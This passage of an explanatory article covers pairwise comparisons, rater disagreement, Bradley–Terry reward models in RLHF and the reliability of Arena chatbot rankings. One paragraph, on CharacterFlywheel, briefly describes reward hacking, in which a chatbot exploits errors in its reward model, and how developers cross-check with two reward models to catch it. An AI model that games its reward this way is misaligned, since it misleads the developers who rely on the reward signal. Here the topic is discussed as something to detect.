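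Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use a gentler formula. Each rater has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the rater judges the items instead of guessing:

P(A beats B) = q × (Bradley–Terry probability) + (1 − q) / 2

Since q cannot be negative, the model may ignore a dissenting rater, but it will never reverse that person's answers.

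### Is a dissenter making mistakes?

All three methods score raters largely by how well they agree with everyone else. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ability score mainly measures discrimination and consistency with other raters. If the newspaper used am-ELO to compare F, G and H, every cyclist would get a negative ability, and filtering out anomalous raters would remove 40 per cent of its readers. The tampering test can't rule out this mistake, because votes the researchers have reversed look the same as votes from someone who sincerely holds the opposite view.

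Dawid and Skene's method could do worse than a plain majority. Suppose half the comments in a large batch divide drivers and cyclists as F and H do, while the groups agree on the rest, and toxic and harmless labels are equally common in both halves. With enough votes per comment, the method would treat the drivers' labels as correct. The cyclists would match those labels half the time, as often as random votes would, so the method would give their votes no weight, even where the groups agree. If more than half the comments divided the groups, the method would treat a cyclist's "toxic" vote as evidence that a comment is harmless.

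*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested for this danger by simulating 150 raters, 80 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in the other, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more of the items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related models all stayed accurate about the majority's opinion but became less accurate about the minority's.

Supporters of weighting can reply that much disagreement is error. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), reports that raters across four language tasks gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time. Keeping every answer would preserve those errors along with the sincere differences.

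A model that allows for differences among raters can also give better results. Aczel and colleagues had people compare compressed images, then repeatedly resampled the answers. Their model ranked the same image method first as it had on the full data in 99 per cent of samples. A Bradley–Terry model that treated all raters alike did so in 75 per cent. When the answers came from raters who had not passed a quality check, only their model correctly ranked the original image above the compressed versions. On a large set of chatbot preferences, however, the two models' figures were almost equal, at 97.5 and 97.3 per cent.

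The image result is good evidence for weighting when a nearly objective answer exists and some raters are careless. It is weaker evidence for weighting toxicity judgements, where a rater who often disagrees may have a different opinion. Deliberate sabotage probably doesn't usually explain such disagreement, since Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of it in any dataset they had collected.

The newspaper can check for careless raters without looking at whether they agree with others on divisive comments. It could show each rater a few pairs twice, and include some pairs on which drivers and cyclists agree, such as a death threat and a thank-you note. A careless rater will contradict earlier answers or fail the easy pairs. A cyclist with a firm minority view will do neither, so that cyclist's judgements should keep full weight.

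### Keeping the disagreement

The other response is to record the disagreement instead of resolving it. For votes, the simplest way is to keep each comment's label distribution, such as 60 per cent "toxic" and 40 per cent "not toxic". *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on a language task in which disagreement persisted as more people answered, so it was not just noise.

Software trained on such data can predict the distribution of labels, and researchers can score each prediction by its distance from the actual distribution. One measure, the Manhattan distance, adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For H, a prediction of 50–50 is off by 0.2 in total, while a prediction that everyone will say "toxic" is off by 0.8. An F1 score based on majority labels would count the second prediction as correct.

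Software can also learn to predict each rater's answers separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) found that this matched or beat training on majority labels in seven subjective tasks. It also points out that majority labels can be inconsistent. If three cyclists happen to judge joke F and three drivers judge an almost identical joke, the two jokes will get opposite labels even though every rater has been consistent.

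Raw distributions still include careless answers. Ivey and colleagues therefore combine the two responses by estimating each rater's carelessness and a separate correct label for each group. Their method recovered most of the minority's opinions in the simulation. Five labels per item gave 92 per cent accuracy when the minority made up 30 per cent of raters, but more than 15 were needed when it made up 10 per cent. Choosing enough raters from each group would be cheaper than adding raters at random.

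With real data, the benefit depended on the task. For politeness, software trained on Ivey and colleagues' group labels predicted each group's answers better than software trained on majority labels or on every rater's raw labels. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant, and the researchers suspect that opinions did not vary systematically between the groups.

Comparisons can produce separate group scores too. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which presents the HUMAINE ranking of chatbots, extends Davidson's version of the Bradley–Terry model by giving each chatbot a general score plus an adjustment for each demographic group. Because a voter may belong to several groups, such as an age group and a political party, the model estimates all the adjustments together to work out which group accounts for a preference. It also estimates them partly from the full dataset,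 which makes the scores of small groups more stable but can understate how far those groups differ from everyone else.

Even large datasets can contain few votes from small groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses HUMAINE votes on 15 models by ethnic group. The largest group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest listed group cast 1,392, an average of about 136 and 13 votes per pair of models. Separate scores for the smallest group would have about three times as much random error as those for the largest.

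The newspaper also has to choose the right groups. Xu and Jurgens warn that group identity does not reliably predict how an individual will answer. Some cyclists, for example, will side with the drivers. Xu and Jurgens also cite evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead groups raters by how much their answers agree. This requires no personal information, but each person must give enough answers to reveal a pattern.

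If the newspaper knows nothing about its raters, it can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate both an average score μ and a spread σ for each item, so that

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

A large spread in the estimated scores suggests that a hidden factor is affecting the raters' answers. Researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The average scores accounted for 89 per cent of the estimated variation in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. This drop revealed the conflict even though the model had no information about which question each rater had answered. A single bell curve cannot show two separate clusters of scores, so the researchers also tried a version that estimates the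 probability of each of several score levels.

If the newspaper scores comments separately for each group, it has to decide what to do when the groups disagree. With a single score, that decision is automatic. If the newspaper removes every comment that a majority of either group calls toxic, it removes both F and H. If it removes only comments that a majority of each group calls toxic, it keeps both. An overall majority vote removes H and keeps F, the same result as a vote among the drivers alone.

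## How are comparisons and votes used to train AI systems?

Chatbot developers often use pairwise comparison and majority voting together. Raters choose between two replies to the same request, and when several raters judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. They use these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that this model scores highly.

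*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls pairwise comparison one of the simplest and most common kinds of feedback. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), developers favour it because they assume people find comparing easier than giving absolute scores.

### From a pair of replies to a trained chatbot

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two or more replies to a prompt, or request, and a rater picks the best one. In an example from a statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a rater compared two replies to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that reply.

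The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model adapted to produce a single number, r, for each reply to a prompt. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) converts d, the gap between the two replies' rewards, into the predicted chance that a rater picks the chosen reply. This is the Bradley–Terry model in its original units, where a gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

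Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa reply 1.2 and the Zuma reply 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance is 69 per cent and the loss is 0.37. If the rewards were swapped, the loss would be 1.17.

| Reward gap (chosen − rejected) | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 31% | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
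| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column shows how strongly training pushes the two rewards apart. It is 1 minus the predicted chance, the same difference between actual and expected score that determines the Elo update.

In the final step, the reward model replaces the human raters. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training also penalises large departures from the chatbot's original behaviour, because the reward model may inaccurately score replies unlike any that raters have seen.

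Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, who built HelpSteer2-Preference, got their best results by having the chatbot write four replies to each prompt and comparing each reply's reward with the average of the other three. If the rewards are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first reply is 2.67 above the average of the others, the second equals it, and the last two are 1.33 below. Training makes the first reply more likely and the last two less likely. Adding 10 to all four rewards would not change these differences, so this step needs only relative scores and doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

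With this method, the model's score on Arena Hard, a test marked by an AI judge, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Its replies became 27 per cent longer, but its score also rose on another test that adjusts for length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. A version trained with DPO scored about 53 on Arena Hard, slightly below the original model.

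### Why a rating table is not enough

Elo labelling produces a table with one score for each item. This works when raters compare each item many times, but replies in preference datasets are rarely compared that often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with the chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had taken part in over 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 each. A typical preference dataset compares each reply only once, so N replies provide N/2 comparisons. With K at 32 and a starting score of 1400, Elo would give every winner 1416 and every loser 1384, and it could not score a new reply.

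A reward model avoids this problem by learning which features of a reply raters prefer. If raters usually prefer accurate replies, the model can give a high score to an accurate reply that nobody has judged. In the simplest version, which statisticians proposed in 1973, an item's score is a weighted sum of its features. This resembles the earlier model of a rater's perception, except that one set of weights has to represent all raters. Modern reward models use neural networks that learn the features as well as the weights.

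A reward model also generalises from raters' mistakes. A wrong answer in an Elo project mostly affects the scores of the two comments compared. But if raters repeatedly choose long replies because they look thorough, a reward model trained on their choices may give padded replies higher scores on every prompt.

Some projects collect more than one comparison per reply. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from rankings of several replies. The developers split each ranking into all possible pairs, so a ranking of four replies gives six.

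Raters normally compare only replies to the same prompt, so the data cannot show whether a good poem deserves a higher reward than a good recipe. Adding the same number to the rewards of all replies to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The rewards from Wang and colleagues' best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, and those numbers have no fixed meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and checking its calibration and its effect on the trained chatbot, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute measure.

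Sun and colleagues suggest comparing replies to different prompts as well as replies to the same prompt. Replies to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so raters should put them in the right order more often. In one of their examples, raters order 67 per cent of pairs correctly, or 84 per cent when the variance in quality is ten times as large. Their proof assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on the gap in quality. This is doubtful when one reply is a poem and the other a recipe, because the rater may simply prefer one of the requests. A chatbot also cannot choose which prompt to answer, so it mainly needs to learn what makes one reply to a given prompt better than another.

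### When several raters judge the same pair

When raters disagree about a pair, the standard approach is to train on the majority's choice (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Diverging Preferences*, 2024). Suppose that on many similar pairs, 60 per cent of raters prefer the more detailed reply. A reward model trained on every vote would learn the corresponding score gap of 0.41. With majority labels from five raters, the detailed reply wins 68 per cent of the pairs, and the gap grows to 0.77. If 80 per cent of raters prefer the detailed reply, the gap grows from 1.39 to 2.79. Majority voting with five raters therefore roughly doubles the gap, making the reward model overconfident about both close calls and clear ones. Doubling every gap would do little harm by itself, because the order of the replies stays the same and the developer can strengthen the penalty to compensate.

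Majority labels can change the ranking when raters belong to groups with different views. In the earlier example with drivers and cyclists, comment J ranked above H because Bradley–Terry scores follow average win rates, and every rater judged J worse than G. With majority labels and many raters, H wins both of its pairs and J wins only one, so H moves to the top. The larger group's narrow preference for H over J now counts as much as the unanimous judgement on J and G.

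Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the differences. They trained reward models on majority labels or on every rater's answer, then looked at how strongly each model favoured one reply. The figures are the average predicted chance that the model's favourite wins:

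| Test pairs | Majority labels | All answers |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% |
| MultiPref, most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, raters agreed on a winner | 75% | 72% |
| HelpSteer2, most raters called it a tie | 67% | 63% |

These averages imply that majority labels roughly doubled the reward gaps in MultiPref, for ties as well as clear winners, but increased them by only about 15 to 35 per cent in HelpSteer2.

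Keeping every answer made the models less confident overall, but it did not help them recognise pairs that divide people. The next table shows how well each model recognises these pairs, given as the chance that it ranks a divided pair as more divisive than another pair, where 0.5 is guessing. The table also shows accuracy, which is how often the model correctly predicts an individual rater's preference.

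| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Spotting division, MultiPref | Spotting division, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| All answers | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Average and spread for each reply | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method. Like the model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, it estimates how widely opinions of a reply vary, but it also uses ties and the strength of each preference. It detected division better without losing accuracy, although 0.58 is not much better than guessing.

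Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers looked for causes in 50 of these disputed pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have several. Differences in length contributed to the disagreement in 38 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, formatting in 20 and 32 per cent, and errors in the replies in 14 and 24 per cent. This suggests that most of the disagreement was about taste, though the researchers had to infer the causes from the texts and agreed with each other only moderately.

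Replacing the raters with an AI judge does not solve the problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (74 per cent of pairs) as when they agreed (73 per cent). *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related problem that it is unclear what pooled preferences measure when several replies to a prompt are all acceptable.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the way developers handle disagreement between raters affects the finished chatbot. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies to gender-related prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned seven models on the ratings. Training on every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than training on majority votes did. Some of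 this difference may be due to the amount of data, because there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 prompt–reply pairs, each of which gets at most one majority label. Lower toxicity doesn't show that a model represents its raters' views more faithfully.

### An early test of ratings and comparisons

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether rating replies and comparing them gave the same result. One group of Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,000 replies from 1 to 7, and another group compared the same replies in 500 pairs. The study averaged three workers' ratings for each reply and used the majority choice of three workers for each pair.

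| Ratings and comparisons of the same pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons conflicted on about 59 per cent of pairs, but most of the conflicts involved a tie. Ordinary disagreement between raters could also explain much of the conflict. Within the comparison task, a fourth worker agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the ratings agreed with the comparisons 63.1 per cent of the time. An average of three ratings should vary less than one worker's choice, so the format may still have had some effect.

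In HelpSteer2, the same raters used both formats, and the results agreed much more closely. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference between the two replies' helpfulness ratings. However, the raters saw both replies while rating them, and the researchers had removed outlying answers.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They used 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, because human feedback on that scale was too expensive. For each of 553 new prompts, a small chatbot wrote 64 replies and the reward model picked the best. People then judged the chosen replies against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the small chatbot's win rate:

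| How people judged the replies | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that a reward model does better when it is evaluated in the format it was trained on. The model trained on comparisons did have a clear lead when people compared replies, but the 0.7-point lead for the model trained on ratings is well within the sampling error for 553 prompts. The comparison model was also trained on nearly twice as many examples, which had cost four times as much to collect. Still, the experiment shows that the evaluation format can change how large an improvement looks.

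### Later tests

For a fairer test, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same HelpSteer2 replies. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two replies higher.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
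| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether raters found the chosen reply slightly better, better or much better. The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the raters' answers. Combining the two formats gave the best score, which a further adjustment raised to 94.1. But differences of less than a point on RewardBench may not mean much. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later Nvidia project, stopped using the benchmark because top scores exceeded 95 per cent and formatting sometimes revealed the right answer.

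Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that strength of preference is essential. Suppose one chatbot avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another has slightly better style on two. Plain comparisons favour the second by two wins to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the chatbot people prefer, however many comparisons it has. The Pell Grant example in the previous section has a similar problem, but the trade-off there is between people instead of prompts.

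One remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. The reward model is then trained to minimise the squared error (r(better) − r(worse) − w)², where w is that amount and r is the model's score for a reply. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such answers, and reported that each took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing the better reply.

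In a small test with chatbots that differed on only three prompts, labellers could say directly which chatbot they preferred. Training on the payments favoured that chatbot in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on plain choices. In full-scale training, the two methods favoured the preferred reply about equally often, in 51.6 and 51.1 per cent of cases. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with larger payments, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent, a modest gain that came from those pairs. The payments were hypothetical, so labellers could name large sums without spending anything.

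A developer who already has ratings faces a different choice, between training on each rating and training on the differences between replies to the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, write the expected rating of reply a to prompt x as

f(x, a) + b(x)

where b is a shift that affects all replies to the prompt equally. Suppose two replies to an easy question get ratings of 4 and 5, and two replies about tax law get 1 and 2. A model that predicts the ratings themselves has to account for the low scores on tax law. The difference is 1 for both prompts, because b cancels, much as a rater's threshold cancels in a comparison.

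Lee and colleagues find that neither approach is always better when the model is a weighted sum of known features. Using differences removes the error that b causes, but it can make the estimates noisier because it discards the absolute level of the ratings. If b is small, predicting the ratings directly can work better. In the earlier experiments they review, training on pairs improved results in mathematical reasoning and in judging speech quality, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari games.

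Coarse ratings seem to lose some information. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 22 per cent more than training on yes-or-no ratings. They did not ask anyone to compare replies, so their study cannot show how well training on comparisons would have worked.

### How projects collect preferences now

Human feedback remains most important where software cannot check the answer, as with stories or advice. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a large dataset Nvidia released in 2025, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs of AI replies. Those rating answers to science questions needed a relevant degree, and those rating code needed experience as software engineers. The dataset's paper notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge replies.

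Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could not call a tie, but they could say that neither reply was valid, and one such answer removed the pair. The researchers then kept the three scores that agreed most, dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than 2, and rounded their average to a whole number. They excluded pairs with an average of 0 from reward-model training.

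These examples show how the rules work:

| Raters' scores | Scores kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Average rounds to 0, not used in training |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Scores differ by 4, pair dropped |
| −2, −2, −1, 2, 2 | −2, −2, −1 | First reply is "better" (−2) |

The first two pairs are not wrongly treated as certain, as they might be under majority voting. But in the third pair, two of the five raters clearly preferred the second reply, and the final label does not record their preference.

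Removing disagreement also makes the remaining data look more reliable. In HelpSteer2-Preference, which used nearly the same rules, agreement between raters was 0.49 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It rose to 0.84 after the researchers removed outliers and disputed pairs, and to 0.88 after they also removed near-ties, which made up 22 per cent of the data. HelpSteer3-Preference's kappa of 0.89 was also calculated after filtering, so it does not measure how often people agree about chatbot replies.

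A strength scale can also bring threshold diversity back, because raters may differ in how large a gap they call "much better". In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's raters judged general questions, science and code, and their scores clustered around −2 and 2. Another company's raters judged replies in other languages, and their scores clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, and that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, so the replies differed less.

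According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers commonly train on rankings and keep any ratings as additional data. Even when raters say how much better one reply is than another, developers often use only which one they preferred. Developers build other datasets from ratings, by pairing the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a random lower-rated one.

Comparisons can also train two kinds of reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in public use, describes one model that scores each reply separately and another that compares two replies and predicts the winner. The developers train the chatbot with the first and evaluate it with both. This helps catch reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to exploit errors in the reward model, because the two models may not make the same errors.

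### Rules that need a yes or no

Comparisons are a poor way to enforce a safety rule. If both replies explain how to build a weapon, raters may pick the clearer one, and training will reward it. The "neither reply is valid" option prevents this by adding an absolute judgement to the comparison. HelpSteer3-Preference removed potentially unsafe prompts and replies before raters saw them, so a developer would need other data to teach a chatbot how to handle such prompts.

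A developer who wants to discard every reply below a fixed standard also needs absolute judgements. A reward model trained only on comparisons can pick the best of ten replies to a prompt, but all ten may fall below the standard. Wang and colleagues recommend reward models trained on ratings for this task, because the models' scores stay close to the original rating scale, where 0 means unhelpful and 4 means perfectly helpful.

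Yes-or-no questions work best when they are specific. Zhang and colleagues classified refusals using an existing set of specific questions, such as whether a reply criticises the user or states clearly that it cannot comply. These questions are more factual than "Is this reply safe?", so people's thresholds should vary less and a majority vote should be more reliable. Won and colleagues likewise divided their questions about protest photographs into specific ones.

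People disagree about when a chatbot should refuse a request. One MultiPref prompt asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the United States government, and raters were divided over whether the chatbot should help. Zhang and colleagues mention a cautious policy of refusing if anyone thinks that complying is unsafe. The result then depends heavily on how many raters the developer asks. If 20 per cent of people object to a reply, the chance of finding at least one objector is 49 per cent with three raters, 67 per cent with five and 89 per cent with ten. In a majority vote of five, the objectors would win only 6 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to protect a minority can instead have the chatbot refuse when the share of people who object reaches a set threshold, but estimating that share reliably takes far more than the usual three to five raters.

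## How reliable are Elo-style rankings of AI models?

Pairwise comparisons can be used to rank finished chatbots as well as to train them. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its main text ranking covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

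According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, after which the site reveals the models' names and picks new models for the next reply. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which studies Arena's voters, lists four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Votes count only if visitors cast them before seeing the names, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

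Arena now uses the Bradley–Terry model instead of Elo because Elo scores depend on the order of the votes, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains. Journalists still call the scores Elo, as the Chinese news site IT之家 does in its weekly report on the rankings, *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

Arena also filters votes before calculating the scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes one filter that removes about 10 per cent of votes because too many visitors entered the same prompt, and another that removes up to 4 per cent because the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity. The calculation then gives less weight to comparisons between models that appear often.

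Arena scores models instead of single replies, so each score is an average over thousands of prompts and voters. That score can change when the mix of prompts changes, even if the model stays the same.

### What a lead is worth

The table shows the leader's expected score against each of six other models, calculated from its rating advantage with the Elo formula. A tie counts as half a win.

| Opponent of Gemini 4 Carbon (1527) | Opponent's score | Lead | Expected score of Gemini 4 Carbon |
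|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2nd | 1520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Muse Wonder, 4th | 1512 | 15 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5th | 1507 | 20 | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 10th | 1501 | 26 | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1305 | 222 | 78.2% |

Someone who compared the first and tenth models on a few dozen prompts would probably not notice which was ahead. The models in seventh to tenth place are within 2 points of each other. A 2-point lead means an expected score of 50.3 per cent, and a 30-point lead means only 54.3 per cent.

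These predictions may be wrong for a particular pair, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the two scores alone are enough to make them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that this kind of assumption fails on Arena when models are similar.

The treatment of ties also affects the gaps between scores. Arena publishes a separate ranking that excludes ties. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Argon had 15,792 votes in that ranking and 20,779 in the main one, so about 24 per cent of its votes were ties. Excluding ties increased Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 from 19 points to 24, but the top four models stayed in the same order.

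### Intervals and rank spreads

Arena gives each score a 95 per cent confidence interval and a rank spread, which is the range of places the model could plausibly hold. These are some of the figures Arena published in mid-November:

| Model | Score | Votes | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 2 | 1–3 |
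| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 3 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 4 | 3–10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 24 | 9–50 |

Arena calculates a model's worst plausible rank by counting the other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own, then adding one. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval goes down to 1516, and only Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder have intervals that reach above that, so its worst plausible rank is third. The best plausible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own.

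A model's rank spread is more informative than its rank. IT之家 reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3 points and fell five places in a week. The fall was consistent with its earlier rank spread, which showed that it could be anywhere from 9th to 50th.

Arena uses a cautious rule that treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 count as tied because each could be third, even though Argon's score interval starts at 1517 and Opus 5.5's ends at 1513. If the errors in the two scores are independent, Argon's lead is 15 points, give or take 8, which is good evidence that voters prefer it.

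Smaller leads take many more votes to confirm. Judging by the current intervals, Arena would need roughly 300,000 votes on each of two models to show that a 2-point lead was not due to chance. None of the top 50 models in the mid-November table had half that many.

Rankings of new models need particular caution because these models have few votes. Michigan Engineering warns that Bradley–Terry can make a newer model look stronger than it is when models have unequal numbers of comparisons. A wide interval can be a sign of this, but it accounts only for chance in the votes, not for voters who differ from a chatbot's other users or voters who reward the wrong things.

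### When two votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing two of 57,477 human votes, or 0.003 per cent, changed the top model in an older Arena dataset from one version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to check the result. Both removed votes were losses by the second-placed model to much weaker ones, ranked 43rd and 45th, and surprising results like these have the most influence on a score.

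Huang and colleagues ask whether removing any tiny set of votes could change the leader. This is a much harder test to pass than one for ordinary random error, since removing two random votes would rarely change the leader.

If two votes can change the leader, the top two models were almost certainly tied to begin with. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has 5,000 votes, mostly from comparisons with evenly matched rivals. Removing two losses to a model that it should beat 95 per cent of the time raises its score by about a quarter of a point, but the confidence interval for its score is about 9 points either way. In mid-November 2026, after more than 90,000 votes on each, Arena still gave both versions of GPT-4 the same score, 1313.

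Rank spreads would show such models as tied, and therefore answer much of the objection, but not all of it. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on confidence intervals, and found that removing a small share of votes sometimes left the leader no longer clearly ahead. Any rule with a sharp boundary has this problem, since a model that barely qualifies as the sole leader can lose that status after a small change. But going from "first" to "tied for first" is less serious than falling behind a rival.

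The result also shows how much data cleaning can affect the rankings. Arena's filter for repeated prompts removes a share of votes thousands of times larger than the share Huang and colleagues removed. When two models are nearly tied, a reasonable change to that filter could change which one ranks higher.

The same test gave very different results on other rankings:

| Ranking | Judges | Results removed to change first place | Share |
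|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench uses 80 questions written to test skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions made its ranking more robust. Expert judges can't fully explain this, because the ranking was also fairly robust when an AI model did the judging. MT-bench also compared only six models. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were harder to change when the gaps between scores were larger, so a clear leader may explain much of the result. The basketball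 ranking supports this explanation, because it was fragile even though the results of the games didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Length and formatting

Voters can prefer a reply because it is long or neatly formatted. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the site estimated the size of this effect and adjusted the scores for it. This adjustment, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

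P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, and σ converts the total into a probability, as it does in a reward model. The four z terms measure how the replies differ in length and use of headings, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how strongly voters respond to one of those differences. The calculation estimates the γ values and the scores together, much as Bugakova and colleagues' model estimates raters' position bias.

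For length, z is based on

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so it measures relative differences. A reply of 40 tokens, or word fragments, counts as much longer than one of 20, but 520 tokens count as almost the same as 500.

Length had the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each measure to a standard deviation of 1, a reply that is one standard deviation longer gains the equivalent of 43 Elo points, which would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 56 per cent. When the researchers left length out, the γ for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long replies tend to contain more lists.

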